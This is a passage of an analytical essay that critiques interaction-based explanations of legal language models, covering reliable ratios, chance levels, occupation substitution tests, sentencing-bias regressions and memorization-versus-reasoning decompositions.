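| LeCaRD | 78.7% | 65.6% | 85.4% | – |
| LEVEN | 78.4% | 77.6% | 83.7% | – |
| LegalBench | 75.3% | 83.1% | – | 76.6% |
| LexGLUE | 98.3% | 96.2% | – | 30.0% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as more than 60%, which is true of every combination of model and dataset except SaulLM on LexGLUE. They also say that more reliable large models typically have less cancellation. But the legal models have no clear advantage in the table. BAI-Law has the lowest figure of the three models on CAIL2018 and the highest on the other two Chinese datasets.

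Even effects with no pattern would mostly cancel. If a case had 25 AND effects and 25 OR effects, all equally strong, and a coin toss decided the sign of each, about 84% of their strength would cancel on average. That figure is only a rough guide, because real effects differ in strength, which usually reduces cancellation. Still, many of the measured figures aren't far from it. This gives some support to the view that much of the interaction strength is noise, although redundant wording can also make effects cancel.

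The strangest figures are for LexGLUE, where SaulLM's is 30% and the general models' are above 96%. These are the human rights cases, for which it is unclear what the models had to answer. With 98% cancellation, the net effect is less than 2% of the total strength, so a reliable ratio for such cases mostly describes effects that offset each other without changing the score.

### What ratio would chance produce?

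Only four of the ten phrases in Andy's case are relevant, so a model that paid no attention to the labels would usually get a ratio below 50%. A result of "more than half unreliable" is therefore less damning than it sounds. Chen and colleagues don't compare their results with this chance level, but readers can calculate it from the labels.

The calculation below, which is not from the study, assumes that a model spreads its effects evenly over all sets of a given size, whatever their labels. Andy's case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases. The case of the punch and the coma has four relevant phrases, six irrelevant ones and no forbidden ones.

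| Effects spread evenly over | Andy's case | Punch case |
|---|---|---|
| Single phrases | 40% | 40% |
| OR sets of any size | 40% | 40% |
| AND pairs | 31% | 67% |
| AND sets of three | 17% | 83% |
| AND sets of four | 7% | 93% |
| *Measured ratio, SaulLM* | *41.5%* | *76.9%* |
| *Measured ratio, BAI-Law* | *44.5%* | *77.0%* |

Ten phrases form 45 pairs. In Andy's case, 15 of those pairs contain no forbidden phrase. One of the 15, {morning, had an argument}, contains no relevant phrase either, which leaves 14 reliable pairs, or 31%. In the punch case, an AND set is unreliable only if all its phrases are irrelevant, as they are in 15 of the 45 pairs. Larger sets almost always include at least one relevant phrase and so count as reliable.

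A ratio of 50% would thus be well above chance in Andy's case. In the punch case, it would be above chance for a model that uses mostly single phrases and well below chance for one that uses mostly AND sets of three. The study averages the ratios over 100 cases with different mixtures of labels, and this average is hard to interpret without the matching chance levels.

The chance level also affects what high-order interactions seem to show. The 2024 version reports that BAI-Law had more unreliable high-order effects than SaulLM, and it attributes such effects to memorising unusual cases. But when a case has several forbidden phrases, nearly every large AND set includes at least one of them, so a model with more high-order AND effects will have more unreliable ones, whether or not it has memorised anything.

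The two cases look quite different when compared with these levels. In Andy's case, a model that ignores the labels would score at most 40% by chance, and the two models score 41.5% and 44.5%. This small difference could easily be luck, because SaulLM's two strongest effects make up around 30% of the total strength in the diagram, and different labels for those two phrases would change the ratio greatly.

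In the punch case, both models appear to do better than chance. Of BAI-Law's 50 strongest interactions, 38 are OR interactions, for which the chance level is 40%, so a ratio of 77% suggests that the model relies disproportionately on the relevant facts. SaulLM's strongest quoted effect is 0.79 for "threw a punch", compared with 0.30 for "dissatisfaction" and 0.07 for "anger". The models seem able to distinguish a criminal act from the emotions surrounding it, but on this measure they are much worse at distinguishing one attacker's acts from another's.

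Two cases can't establish this as a general difference, but the existing data could. For each case, a researcher could keep the model's effects, shuffle the ten labels and recalculate the ratio to see how often random labels fit the effects as well as the experts' labels do. Andy's case has only 3,150 possible arrangements of the labels, and a researcher could test them all without running the language model again.

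### When the model can't see what Andy did

Calling effects like {with a shovel} unreliable has a deeper problem. A single-phrase AND effect comes from versions of the case in which the other nine phrases are masked. The names remain visible as background, so the text still shows that Bob did something to Charlie with a shovel. However, all of Andy's relevant actions are hidden. The text shows only that Andy and Bob are both defendants, that they deceived Charlie, and that a violent incident may have followed.

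A sensible person who had to guess Andy's charge from this text would take Bob's weapon, the shovel, into account, because it suggests violence and so makes assault more likely than, say, fraud. That is reasonable when most of the facts are missing. It becomes a mistake only if the shovel still affects the verdict when Andy's own actions are visible.

The reliable ratio doesn't separate these two situations well. The following example uses invented scores for two models. Model A uses Bob's shovel only when its input omits that Andy bit Charlie, while in Model B the shovel counts against Andy in every case.

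| Phrases left visible | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "with a shovel" (Bob) | 1 | 1 |
| "bit" (Andy) | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| **Reliable ratio, AND effects only** | **50%** | **67%** |
| **Reliable ratio, sparsest AND-OR effects** | **75%** | **50–67%** |

Model A judges the full case correctly, since adding the shovel to the bite does not change its score. With AND effects only, "bit" has an effect of 2, "with a shovel" has an effect of 1, and the pair has an effect of −1. The −1 cancels the shovel's influence when the bite is also visible, as a careful judge would, but it still counts as unreliable because the pair contains a forbidden phrase. Model A therefore scores lower than model B, which makes the mistake that the ratio should detect.

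Using both kinds of interaction ranks the models correctly. The sparsest explanation of model A has an effect of 1 for "bit" and an OR effect of 1 for the pair, and half of the OR effect is unreliable. Model A's ratio is therefore only 75%, although it made no mistake about the full case. Model B's ratio isn't unique, because several explanations with the same total strength give values between 50% and 67%.

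A similar problem may affect the −1.04 for "death". When the only visible fact is that Bob caused Charlie's death, a lower score for assault may reflect a higher probability of a homicide charge. The early version of the study notes among its limitations that negative interactions may support other judgments that could also be correct.

One of the 1,024 masked versions of the case hides only Bob's four phrases. Comparing its score with that of the complete case measures more directly how much Bob's actions affect the verdict on Andy when Andy's own actions are visible. *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* claims that removing "death" and "with a shovel" would significantly affect SaulLM's confidence in the charge against Andy, but gives no figure alongside the claim. The single-phrase effects aren't enough to check this, because −1.04 and 0.93 nearly cancel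 and the result would depend on the combinations that include these phrases.

### How firm are the labels?

Chen and colleagues publish the annotators' votes for three cases. In Andy's case, 149 of the 160 votes (93%) agreed with the final labels. Agreement was 95% for the punch case and 100% for the robbery. High agreement is to be expected here, because experts picked these cases for their clarity. Chen and colleagues don't report agreement for the other cases.

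The annotators' few disagreements make sense. In the punch case, all 16 called "anger" irrelevant where it spreads between the two men, but three called it relevant where Andy throws the punch "in anger". Three also considered Bob's "hit" relevant to the charge against Andy. In many legal systems, a person who takes part in a joint attack can be liable for what a companion does, so Bob's actions may be relevant if he and Andy were acting together, which the shortened description doesn't make clear.

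High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right or consistent. In the fraud case where the victim wants easy money, the defendant uses "false information" to take his money. The study labels that phrase irrelevant, although deception is what distinguishes fraud from other ways of taking someone's money. In the fraud case where the victim has a criminal record, it labels "falsely claimed" relevant. Labeling "false information" relevant too would raise both models' ratios in the first case, including SaulLM's 35.3%, which is one of the lowest in the table of cases above.

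The labels changed between versions too. In the 2024 version, "causing" was an irrelevant phrase in the punch case. In the 2026 version, all 16 annotators called it relevant. The published ratios for the two main cases also changed:

| Case and model | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's case, SaulLM | 21.5% | 41.5% |
| Andy's case, BAI-Law | 22.6% | 44.5% |
| Punch case, SaulLM | 71.5% | 76.9% |
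| Punch case, BAI-Law | 61.2% | 77.0% |

The ratios for Andy's case roughly doubled between the two versions, though the formula for the ratio didn't change. The individual effects that appear in both versions are also identical, including SaulLM's 0.93 for "with a shovel" and BAI-Law's −0.43 for "death". Chen and colleagues don't explain why the ratios rose. The most likely reason is new labels, perhaps for "chased" and "with an axe", but a different choice of salient interactions could also have contributed.

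In the punch case, the 2024 version reported that the reliable share of interaction strength was about ten percentage points lower for BAI-Law than for SaulLM. In the 2026 version, the two models are level. This ratio can move by 20 points between two versions of the same analysis, so it isn't precise enough to rank models that differ by three points.

### A warning and not a benchmark

Chen and colleagues describe their work as a risk warning, meant to give enough examples to alert other researchers to flaws that accuracy scores miss. They acknowledge that they can't cover all legal cases and that their labels don't capture every kind of problematic phrase. They don't claim to rank the models, and they think current models use so many problematic interactions that comparing their quality wouldn't be meaningful.

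This limit on the claim is sensible, but the paper explains it only by faults in the models. The measure may also make the models hard to compare, because a good model can lose points for reasonable guesses about masked text, and the ratio depends on how many phrases of each kind a case contains.

The study is still useful for showing that facts about the wrong person can strongly affect a model's output even when the model gives the correct charge. Auditors can also use it to choose which phrases to test. It gives much weaker support to the claim that over half of the grounds for these verdicts are unreasonable, because it doesn't establish what ratio a sound judge would get.

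That missing reference point matters more if the reliable ratio is used to improve models, as Chen and colleagues suggest. They propose giving extra weight in fine-tuning to cases that a model judges correctly with a low ratio, or rewarding a high ratio in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could raise its ratio by learning to separate Andy's actions from Bob's. But it could also drop the negative interactions that correct a first guess, since these count as unreliable whenever they involve a forbidden phrase. Before anyone trains on the ratio, it would be worth checking whether models with higher ratios make fewer mistakes on new cases with several defendants.

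## Do the spurious combinations change the verdict?

An interaction that looks unreasonable may make no difference to the answer, because other interactions offset it or because the answer leads the alternatives by a wide margin. To test this directly, one can change the suspicious words and see whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues do this for only one kind of detail, a person's occupation. Other researchers have run the same kind of test on far more cases without using interactions.

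### A robbery victim with five occupations

In the main example, Andy walks home late on a Wednesday night after "a day's work", and two men with a knife follow him and take his belongings. Chen and colleagues prompted SaulLM, the English legal model, to name the charge against the men in one word. They used five versions of the prompt that differ only in Andy's occupation. All the effects below are on the score for "Robbery", even where the model gave a different answer. A dash marks an effect that the published diagrams don't show.

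| Andy's occupation | SaulLM's answer | Effect of the occupation alone | Effect of the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings" | Reliable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robbery | 0.19 | 0.22 | 81.4% |
| Lawyer | Robbery | 0.13 | – | 82.6% |
| Policeman | Robbery | 0.16 | 0.20 | 84.2% |
| Volunteer | Not mentioned | – | 0.06 | 84.0% |
| Programmer | Not mentioned | 0.20 | 0.22 | 82.9% |

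Chen and colleagues conclude that the interactions involving the occupation were important in changing the answer. The comparison of the judge with the volunteer fits this. One effect drops out of the diagram and the other falls by 0.16. Together they lose up to about 0.35, which would cut the odds of "Robbery" by about 30%. That would lower a probability of 55% to 46%, but one of 90% only to 86%. So the explanation holds if SaulLM's probability for "Robbery" was already close to 50%.

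The programmer doesn't fit, because his two occupation effects are almost the same as the judge's, yet the model answers "Not mentioned". The diagrams for the policeman and the programmer share ten interactions, which add up to 3.89 for the policeman and 3.93 for the programmer. On these figures, "Robbery" has slightly more support in the programmer version, where the model doesn't give that answer.

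The missing information is probably the score for "Not mentioned", which the study doesn't analyse. If "a programmer" raises that score, the answer can change while the support for "Robbery" stays the same.

The diagrams also give a rough idea of how noisy the effects are. The AND effect of "a day's work" is computed from versions of the case in which the occupation is masked, so changing the occupation should not affect it. Yet it ranges from 0.55 for the policeman to 0.67 for the judge. This variation must come from the method, for example from the trained baseline or from how the optimisation splits the score into AND and OR parts. The differences between the judge, lawyer, policeman and programmer in the third column are smaller than this variation, and I wouldn't read anything into them on their own. Only the volunteer's drop clearly exceeds it.

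"Not mentioned" is an odd verdict. The text describes a robbery without naming a charge, so SaulLM may have treated the prompt as a reading exercise rather than a legal question. Even so, the victim's job shouldn't affect which way it treats the prompt. The study doesn't report a control, such as changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday", that would show whether the answer depends on the occupation in particular or changes after almost any edit.

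BAI-Law, the Chinese legal model, answered "Robbery" for all five occupations, even though the effect of the occupation alone was 0.29 for the judge and 0.11 for the policeman. That difference is larger than any among the judge, lawyer, policeman and programmer in SaulLM.

### What the reliable ratio misses

SaulLM's reliable ratio is higher for the volunteer (84.0%), where the model fails to name the crime, than for the judge (81.4%), where it succeeds. One reason is that part of the model's dependence on the occupation counts as reliable. The set of "a judge", "a day's work" and "belongings" is classed as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and none of the three is forbidden. The set's effect of 0.22 therefore raises the ratio, even though that effect disappears when the occupation is masked.

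By a rough calculation from the plotted effects, counting this set as unreliable would lower the judge's ratio by about five percentage points and the volunteer's by about one. The gap between the two versions would grow from under three points to about six. The same thing happens in BAI-Law, where {a judge, belongings} has a "reliable" effect of 0.23.

An easy fix would be for the annotators to label the occupation as forbidden instead of irrelevant. Every AND interaction that includes it would then count as unreliable. The ratio would still combine the occupation's effects with those of everything else in the case, so an auditor looking for bias would do better to read the individual effects.

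### Other occupations, and words about greed and anger

Chen and colleagues changed the defendant's occupation in three more cases:

| Case | Model | Change of occupation | Answers | Reliable ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from a postal warehouse | SaulLM | Lawyer to programmer | "Larceny", then "Theft" | 63.7%, 57.3% |
| Fraud with a promised bank loan | SaulLM | Telephone service to volunteer | "Fraud" both times | 30.1%, 32.7% |
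| Injury with a wooden pickaxe | BAI-Law | Former thief to miner | "Intentional injury" both times | 41.3%, 40.1% |

The only change here is from "Larceny" to "Theft", and larceny is a traditional legal name for theft. In the fraud case, one of the two occupations has an effect of 1.01 by itself, five times the effect of "a judge" in the robbery case. The answer is still "Fraud" with either occupation. In these few examples, the size of an occupation's effect is a poor predictor of whether changing it changes the verdict.

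Some of the emotional and moralising language that Chen and colleagues inserted into other cases also has strong effects. In the kitchen-knife killing, "extremely violent" adds 0.41 to SaulLM's score for first-degree murder, compared with 2.42 for the phrase that reports the death. In the fraud on a man who wants easy money, "driven by greed" adds 0.53, about half as much as "defraud". In the theft through a victim's phone, "greed" has an effect of 1.17 in one of the two models, more than any reliable effect listed for that model.

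The researchers inserted these phrases, so they could have compared the verdicts with and without them, but they don't report doing so. The study keeps only cases where the models named the correct charge with the phrases in place, so the phrases didn't lead to a wrong charge in those cases, though they may have made the models more confident than the facts justify.

A changed verdict would also be harder to interpret here than in the robbery case. Murder and theft both depend on the defendant's intent, and a word like "viciously" can be weak evidence of intent. A victim's occupation has no such connection to the charge of robbery.

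### Substitution tests on real judgments

Measuring how often irrelevant facts change a model's judgment takes more than a handful of cases. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on altered versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Their legal experts listed 65 attributes that shouldn't affect a sentence, with 161 possible values. They include traits of the defendant or the victim, such as gender, ethnicity and wealth, and details of the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

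For each attribute, the researchers located the passage that states it and swapped in each alternative, which produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. They didn't vary an attribute for crimes to which it is legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in cases of accepting bribes, since holding a particular job can be part of that offence.

They then compared the prison sentences that a model gave to different versions of the same judgment, using a regression:

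ln(months + 1) = γ + Σ_j α_j · attribute_j + Σ_i β_i · judgment_i + error

The β terms account for everything specific to a judgment, such as the seriousness of the crime. Each α then measures how much one value of an attribute changes the length of the sentence relative to a reference value. An α of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

On average, changing an attribute changed the output in more than 15% of judgments, with the models set to minimise randomness. Some of these changes may still be random, since Hu and colleagues note that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at that setting. This randomness affects the regression less, because random changes don't consistently favour one group.

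With 96 comparisons per model and a significance threshold of 0.1, about ten would look significant by chance. In 14 of 15 models, more comparisons were significant than chance would likely produce. The test treats the 96 comparisons as independent, although they draw on the same 1,100 judgments, so it probably overstates the certainty somewhat. It also doesn't measure how many months each significant attribute adds, and in a sample this large even a small shift can be significant.

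The direction of the shifts makes chance even less plausible. When the defendant's gender mattered, the models were generally more lenient to women. When household registration mattered, they tended to give longer sentences to people registered in rural areas. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had a significant effect in only one.

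More accurate models also tended to be more biased, which suggests that they pick up the courts' biases along with their sentencing habits. Even so, the models were not very accurate overall, with an average error of about 65 months. Most were small or medium-sized and didn't use extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Hu and colleagues found no significant improvement with newer or larger models in their sample, or with the one DeepSeek reasoning model they tried.

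Substitution is now a common way to test legal models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey, lists it among the usual methods for studying fairness and robustness. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) applies it to Korean court decisions, changing only protected attributes such as gender, nationality, regional origin or socioeconomic status. A separate part of the benchmark adds a leading instruction, such as one favouring a lower court's decision despite a contrary ruling, and checks whether the model follows it.

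### What each kind of test can find

The two methods are closely related. By universal matching, masking one phrase i in the complete prompt lowers the score by:

v(x) − v(x_{N∖{i}}) = Σ_{S ∋ i} I_and(S) + I_or({i})

Masking a single phrase lowers the score by the sum of all the AND effects that involve the phrase, plus its own OR effect. Larger OR interactions don't contribute, because their other phrases are still visible. If two versions of a case differ only in the occupation, masking it turns both into the same text, so the difference between their scores is the difference between their sums, provided the analyst masks both the same way. A substitution test measures that difference with two runs of the model, and interactions show which combinations it comes from.

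Discrimination by occupation is a difference in how the model treats a judge and a programmer, but masking compares each with a blank. If a model added 0.2 to the score for "Robbery" whenever the text gave the victim any occupation, interaction analysis would report an unreliable effect in every version, even though the model would treat judges and programmers alike.

Substitution also requires far fewer runs of the model. Five were enough to show that SaulLM's answer depends on the occupation, while extracting the interactions for all five versions took 5,120. Substitution also works with models that return only text, whereas interaction analysis needs token probabilities.

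Substitution can't find an influence that nobody thought to test. In the robbery case, "a day's work" has a stronger effect than the occupation or any other irrelevant phrase (0.67 in the judge's version). Few people would put that phrase on a list of possible biases. An auditor could test its influence by removing it or replacing it with "a long shift", but Chen and colleagues don't report doing either.

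Interactions may also help researchers find biases that appear only when attributes are combined. Hu and colleagues vary one attribute at a time and average over many judgments. If a model were harsher only towards rural defendants without a lawyer, that average could hide most of the effect. A strong interaction between the two facts would give the researchers a reason to vary them together.

### Predicting and correcting mistakes

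Suspicious interactions are useful as a warning only if models that have them make more mistakes on new cases. The robbery is the only case in the legal study that comes close to testing this. Its reliable ratio does not distinguish the versions that SaulLM got right (81.4%, 82.6% and 84.2%) from the other two (82.9% and 84.0%), but five versions of one case are too few to show whether suspicious interactions predict mistakes.

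A proper test could start from the altered judgments that Hu and colleagues assembled. Researchers would shorten a few hundred of them, extract the interactions from the original versions, and use those interactions to predict which attributes would change the sentence if altered. They could then compare the predictions with the models' answers. The closest evidence is the SPEX test of removing phrases, but it measured how much the score changed, not whether the model's answer became wrong.

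Chen and colleagues propose several ways to correct a model, in addition to the weighting and reward schemes described earlier. Developers could use unreliable interactions to decide which altered training examples to write, such as the same case with different occupations. They could penalise a model during reinforcement learning when its next word depends more heavily on unreliable interactions. They could also train two models together and penalise differences between their interactions, on the theory that sound reasoning is what models have in common.

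The paper tests none of these proposals. The last one, training models to agree, would not discourage the positive effect of "a judge" in the robbery case, because SaulLM and BAI-Law both have it. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since even 10,000 training examples with ten phrases each would take about 10 million model runs every time the developers updated the interactions.

Writing altered examples looks the most practical, but developers can already do that from a list of protected attributes. Using interactions to help choose the examples is worth the extra work only if those examples reduce bias more than the same number chosen from such a list. In the one correction described so far, Shen and colleagues deleted a line break, which fixed the prompt but did not change the model.

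## Do answers that require reasoning decompose into interactions?

Most of the answers discussed so far are a single word or the short name of a crime, given without intermediate steps. Other questions require a model to combine several facts, and it may write many steps before it answers. Universal matching still holds, as it does for any set of scores. But what an analyst can learn about the reasoning from the interactions depends on which text they mask and which text they score.

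### Answers of several words

The AND-OR studies score an answer of several tokens by adding up the log-odds of each token given the tokens before it. The analyst masks phrases in the prompt but never in the answer. For example, if a model's answer to a criminal case is "intentional injury", "intentional" stays in place when the model scores "injury", even if the masked prompt would have led it to start its answer differently.

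The formulas for the effects only add and subtract scores, so the effects add up too. If the analyst splits every score into AND and OR parts by the same fixed rule, such as assigning all of it to AND, the effect of a set S on the whole answer is the sum of its effects on the individual words:

I(S) = Σ_t I_t(S)

Here t numbers the words of the answer. The equality can fail when the L1 objective chooses a separate split for each word. The scores below are invented:

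| Phrases left visible | First word | Second word | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The sparsest explanation is an OR interaction between A and B for the first word and an AND interaction between them for the second. In the last column, each visible phrase adds 1, so an analyst who looks only at the whole answer could conclude that A and B don't interact, and miss the combinations that matter for individual words. The OR and AND interactions together have a total strength of 2, as do the separate effects of A and B, so the L1 objective gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

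Adding log-odds also gives a lot of weight to words that are almost certain. Raising a word's probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the score, as much as raising another word's probability from 50% to 91%. Once the answer begins with "intentional", the word "injury" may be close to certain, and small changes in its probability can count as much as the choice of charge. For generated answers, Kang and colleagues instead use the average log-probability of the tokens. On that scale, before averaging, the rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 and the rise from 50% to 91% adds 0.6.

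If the model writes out its reasoning first, the analyst can score that text as part of the answer, or leave it visible as background and score only the final answer. Scoring the reasoning explains why the model wrote those sentences, but hundreds of routine words could outweigh the few that decide the result. If the reasoning is left as background and ends with "so the charge is assault", the model can copy the verdict from there, and masking the facts of the case will barely change the score. Neither choice shows how one step supports another, which requires treating the steps themselves as input phrases.

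### Memorized patterns and the effect of a premise

Cases where the model has to use a fact given in the prompt are easier to analyse. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed attempt at this in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*. They divide a prompt into a premise, such as "Caren works as a teacher", and a question, such as "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". The expected next word is "teacher".

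They extract interactions among ten words of the question, once with the premise and once without it. Without the premise, the model can rely only on its training, so they treat those effects as memorization. They treat the changes from adding the premise as in-context reasoning. They accept that no clear line separates memory from reasoning in general, since a model has also memorized its rules of reasoning, so they limit their definitions to this contrast.

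Two axioms make the definitions precise. Condition dependence requires all reasoning effects to vanish when the premise is removed. Variable independence requires memorized facts and reasoning to have the same effects in all logically equivalent prompts. If the score for one wording differs from the average over equivalent wordings, Lou and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call chaotic memorization. For example, the score might change because the premise mentions that Caren likes singing.

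These axioms lead to three effects for each set S of question words:

foundational memorization = I(S | question alone)

in-context reasoning = I(S | average of equivalent prompts) − I(S | question alone)

chaotic memorization = I(S | original prompt) − I(S | average of equivalent prompts)

The three add up to the effect of S in the original prompt. To calculate the average, Lou and colleagues wrote nine variants of each prompt. Two added or removed irrelevant background, two paraphrased the premise, and five changed a name or an object. They averaged the model's scores over all ten versions before extracting the interactions.

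They then sort the reasoning effects by what they do to the memorized effect, which here means the foundational and chaotic parts together. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Type | Memorized effect | Reasoning effect | Effect with the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Eliminated | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Reversed | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

"Eliminated" is a strong word for this category. An effect that falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 belongs to it as well.

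### Emily and the piano

One of the study's prompts starts with the premise that Peter is a pianist. The question adds that Emily is his apprentice and that they practise together every day, then ends with "Emily plays the", which the model should complete with "piano". The pair {Emily, plays} had a large effect on that word, and 76% of that effect was foundational memorization.

Suppose the pair has an effect of 0.76 in the question alone, 0.95 in the average of the equivalent prompts, and 1.00 in the original prompt. Only the 76% comes from the study. The foundational part is then 0.76, the reasoning part is 0.95 − 0.76 = 0.19, and the chaotic part is 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. On these numbers, the pair would favour "piano" about three-quarters as strongly if the prompt had never mentioned Peter's profession.

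Lou and colleagues conclude that the model had wrongly learned to associate "Emily plays" with the piano. They exploited this by replacing "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", and the model answered "violin".

We can't learn much about Emily from that result, because Joshua Bell is a famous violinist, and that fact conflicts with the premise. Replacing "Emily" with another ordinary name would be a better test, but the study's renamed versions of this prompt change Peter to Adam, Billy, Ben, Tobias or Tim and always keep Emily. "Piano" may simply be a common word after "plays the", whoever is playing.

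### What the reasoning share measures

Lou and colleagues tested three models on ten prompts and their variants. For each model, they added up the strengths of the three kinds of effect and calculated each kind's share of the total. They report the reasoning and chaotic shares, and the foundational share is the remainder:

| Model | Foundational memorization | In-context reasoning | Chaotic memorization |
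|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 39.1% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 49.6% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0% | 45.2% | 7.8% |

The reasoning share rises from the weakest model to the strongest, but the ranking is uncertain because there are only ten prompts and the standard deviation is 3 to 7 percentage points. Lou and colleagues also don't explain how they masked the input to GPT-3.5-Turbo. The method masks a word by replacing its embedding, and OpenAI offered this model only as an online service, without access to embeddings.

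The reasoning share also counts the erasure of memorized effects, so it does not measure how much of the answer the model worked out. Suppose a pair of words has an effect of 1 in the question alone and no effect once the premise is visible. The foundational effect is 1 and the reasoning effect is −1, so each makes up 50% of the total strength. If a premise erased every memorized effect and added nothing, the reasoning share would be exactly 50%. The measured shares of 39% to 45% could therefore come largely from erasure.

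The study's other main finding supports the same conclusion. Without the premise, the models had effects at every order. Adding the premise mostly weakened memorized effects, especially high-order ones, and strengthened or reversed a small number of low-order ones. Lou and colleagues interpret this as the model using the premise to filter out irrelevant memories. A simpler possibility is that the exact wording of the question matters less once the premise nearly gives away the answer. After "Kate lives in Paris", a model needs fewer clues from the question to predict where James lives.

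The optimisation that splits the scores could also produce apparent reasoning effects. Two runs on the same BERT model produced very different interactions, so subtracting one extraction from another could leave a difference even if the premise had no influence. However, the chaotic effects also come from subtracting separate extractions and make up less than 8% of the total, so unstable splits probably account for only a small part of the reasoning share.

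### Does a change caused by a premise deserve the name reasoning?

A model can use a premise without reasoning about it. In seven of the ten prompts, the expected answer or a closely related word appears in the premise, as with "teacher", "Paris", "English" and "cats". In an eighth, "James is the son of John. Mary is the mother of", the answer "James" appears in the question and is the obvious guess even without the premise that Mary is John's wife. The only two prompts that require counting are about a month's holiday starting in June and a three-day train journey starting on a Friday.

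For most of these prompts, a model could do well by copying a suitable word from the premise. It would need to recognize that "works as a" calls for an occupation, but it could ignore the relationship between Emily and Caren. This copying would count as in-context reasoning in the study, because it disappears without the premise.

The definitions do exclude the crudest kind of copying, though. The premise stays visible throughout and only the question words are masked. If the word "teacher" in the premise raises the score for "teacher" even when the question is hidden, that gain goes into the starting score. Here are some invented scores for "teacher":

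| | Question words masked | Question words visible | Sum of interaction effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the premise | −8 | −4 | 4 |
| With the premise | −3 | 3 | 6 |

With the question visible, adding the premise raises the score by 7, from −4 to 3. Under Lou and colleagues' general definition, this whole difference counts as in-context reasoning. But the sum of the interaction effects rises by only 2, from 4 to 6. The other 5 points come from a rise in the starting score. Their breakdown into memorization and reasoning leaves out the starting score, so its reasoning share covers only changes in the effects of the question words.

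This also means that no interaction in the study contains a word from the premise. The explanation can show that {colleague, Caren} has a larger effect when the premise is present, but it can't show that the model linked "Caren" in the question to "Caren" and "teacher" in the premise. To show that, the analyst would have to mask words in both the premise and the question and look for interactions that include words from each.

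A few extra prompts would help separate reasoning from copying. One could place James in a different city from Kate and end with the question of where he lives. If the premise about Paris raised the score for "Paris" by the same amount as before, the model would not be using the relationship. Another could give the teaching job to Tom, who has no connection with Emily. Until such controls rule out copying, "context effect" is a more accurate name than "in-context reasoning effect".

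### Comparing interactions with human evidence

HotpotQA, the question-answering dataset in the SPEX experiments, provides an outside standard. Human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues checked whether the strongest interactions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct consisted of those sentences. Their measure is:

recovery = (1 / r) · Σ_{i=1}^{r} |A ∩ S_i| / |S_i|

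A is the set of annotated sentences, S_i is the i-th most important interaction, and r is 10. An interaction among two annotated sentences and one other sentence therefore scores 2/3.

Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with two indices that cover every combination of up to three sentences, since no question in the test needs more than three. SPEX had the highest recovery for every number of model runs tested and came close to its best result with relatively few. In one example with 128 sentences, the three-sentence interaction that SPEX ranked most important consisted of exactly the three annotated sentences. There are 341,376 ways to choose three sentences out of 128, so this match can't plausibly be luck, although they presumably chose the example because it worked.

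This is better evidence about reasoning than the premise study, because the annotators' choices don't depend on the model and the interactions link pieces of evidence. But the recovery measure gives full credit to a single annotated sentence as well as to a combination, so a high average shows that the model relies on the right sentences, not that it combines them. The 128-sentence example is more informative about whether the model combines sentences, since a strong three-sentence term means that their effects don't simply add up.

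Kang and colleagues also looked at a failure of reasoning. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so pulling the lever is pointless. The prompt adds that pulling it may cause physical strain. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

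Kang and colleagues explained the model's score for "true". Shapley values showed that the two occurrences of "trolley" lowered it the most. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to that version.

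The interpretation is plausible, and the interaction supports it better than the single-word values do, because it identifies a combination of words that recalls the familiar puzzle. An easy test would be to replace "trolley" with "cart" and "lever" with "switch". If the model was responding to the familiar wording, it should then make the mistake less often.

### Does low order rule out long reasoning?

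In their legal study, Chen and colleagues draw the much broader conclusion that the low orders of the interactions challenge the idea that language models reason in long chains. They compare the models to a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, even though the models' written chains of thought appear to show reasoning.

But the models apparently didn't write any such chain before the verdicts the study analysed. In the scoring formula, no answer tokens come before the first word of the charge. The procedure gives the model the case, takes the resulting judgment as the answer, and scores that answer on the masked cases. This also applies to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The results therefore describe immediate verdicts and can't show what the models would do if they reasoned through the case first.

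Order is also a poor measure of how much computation an answer takes. It counts the input phrases that must be present together, which can differ greatly from the number of steps needed to process them. The answer to "What is the 1,000th prime number?" (7,919) depends on very few words, so its interactions would have low orders. But finding it takes thousands of operations unless the answer is already stored.

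A high-order interaction can also come from a simple computation. A program that checks whether a ten-word sentence matches one in its memory has an interaction of order 10 because it needs all ten words, but it only makes a comparison. In the trolley example, a fourth-order interaction accompanied what looks like a memorized response.

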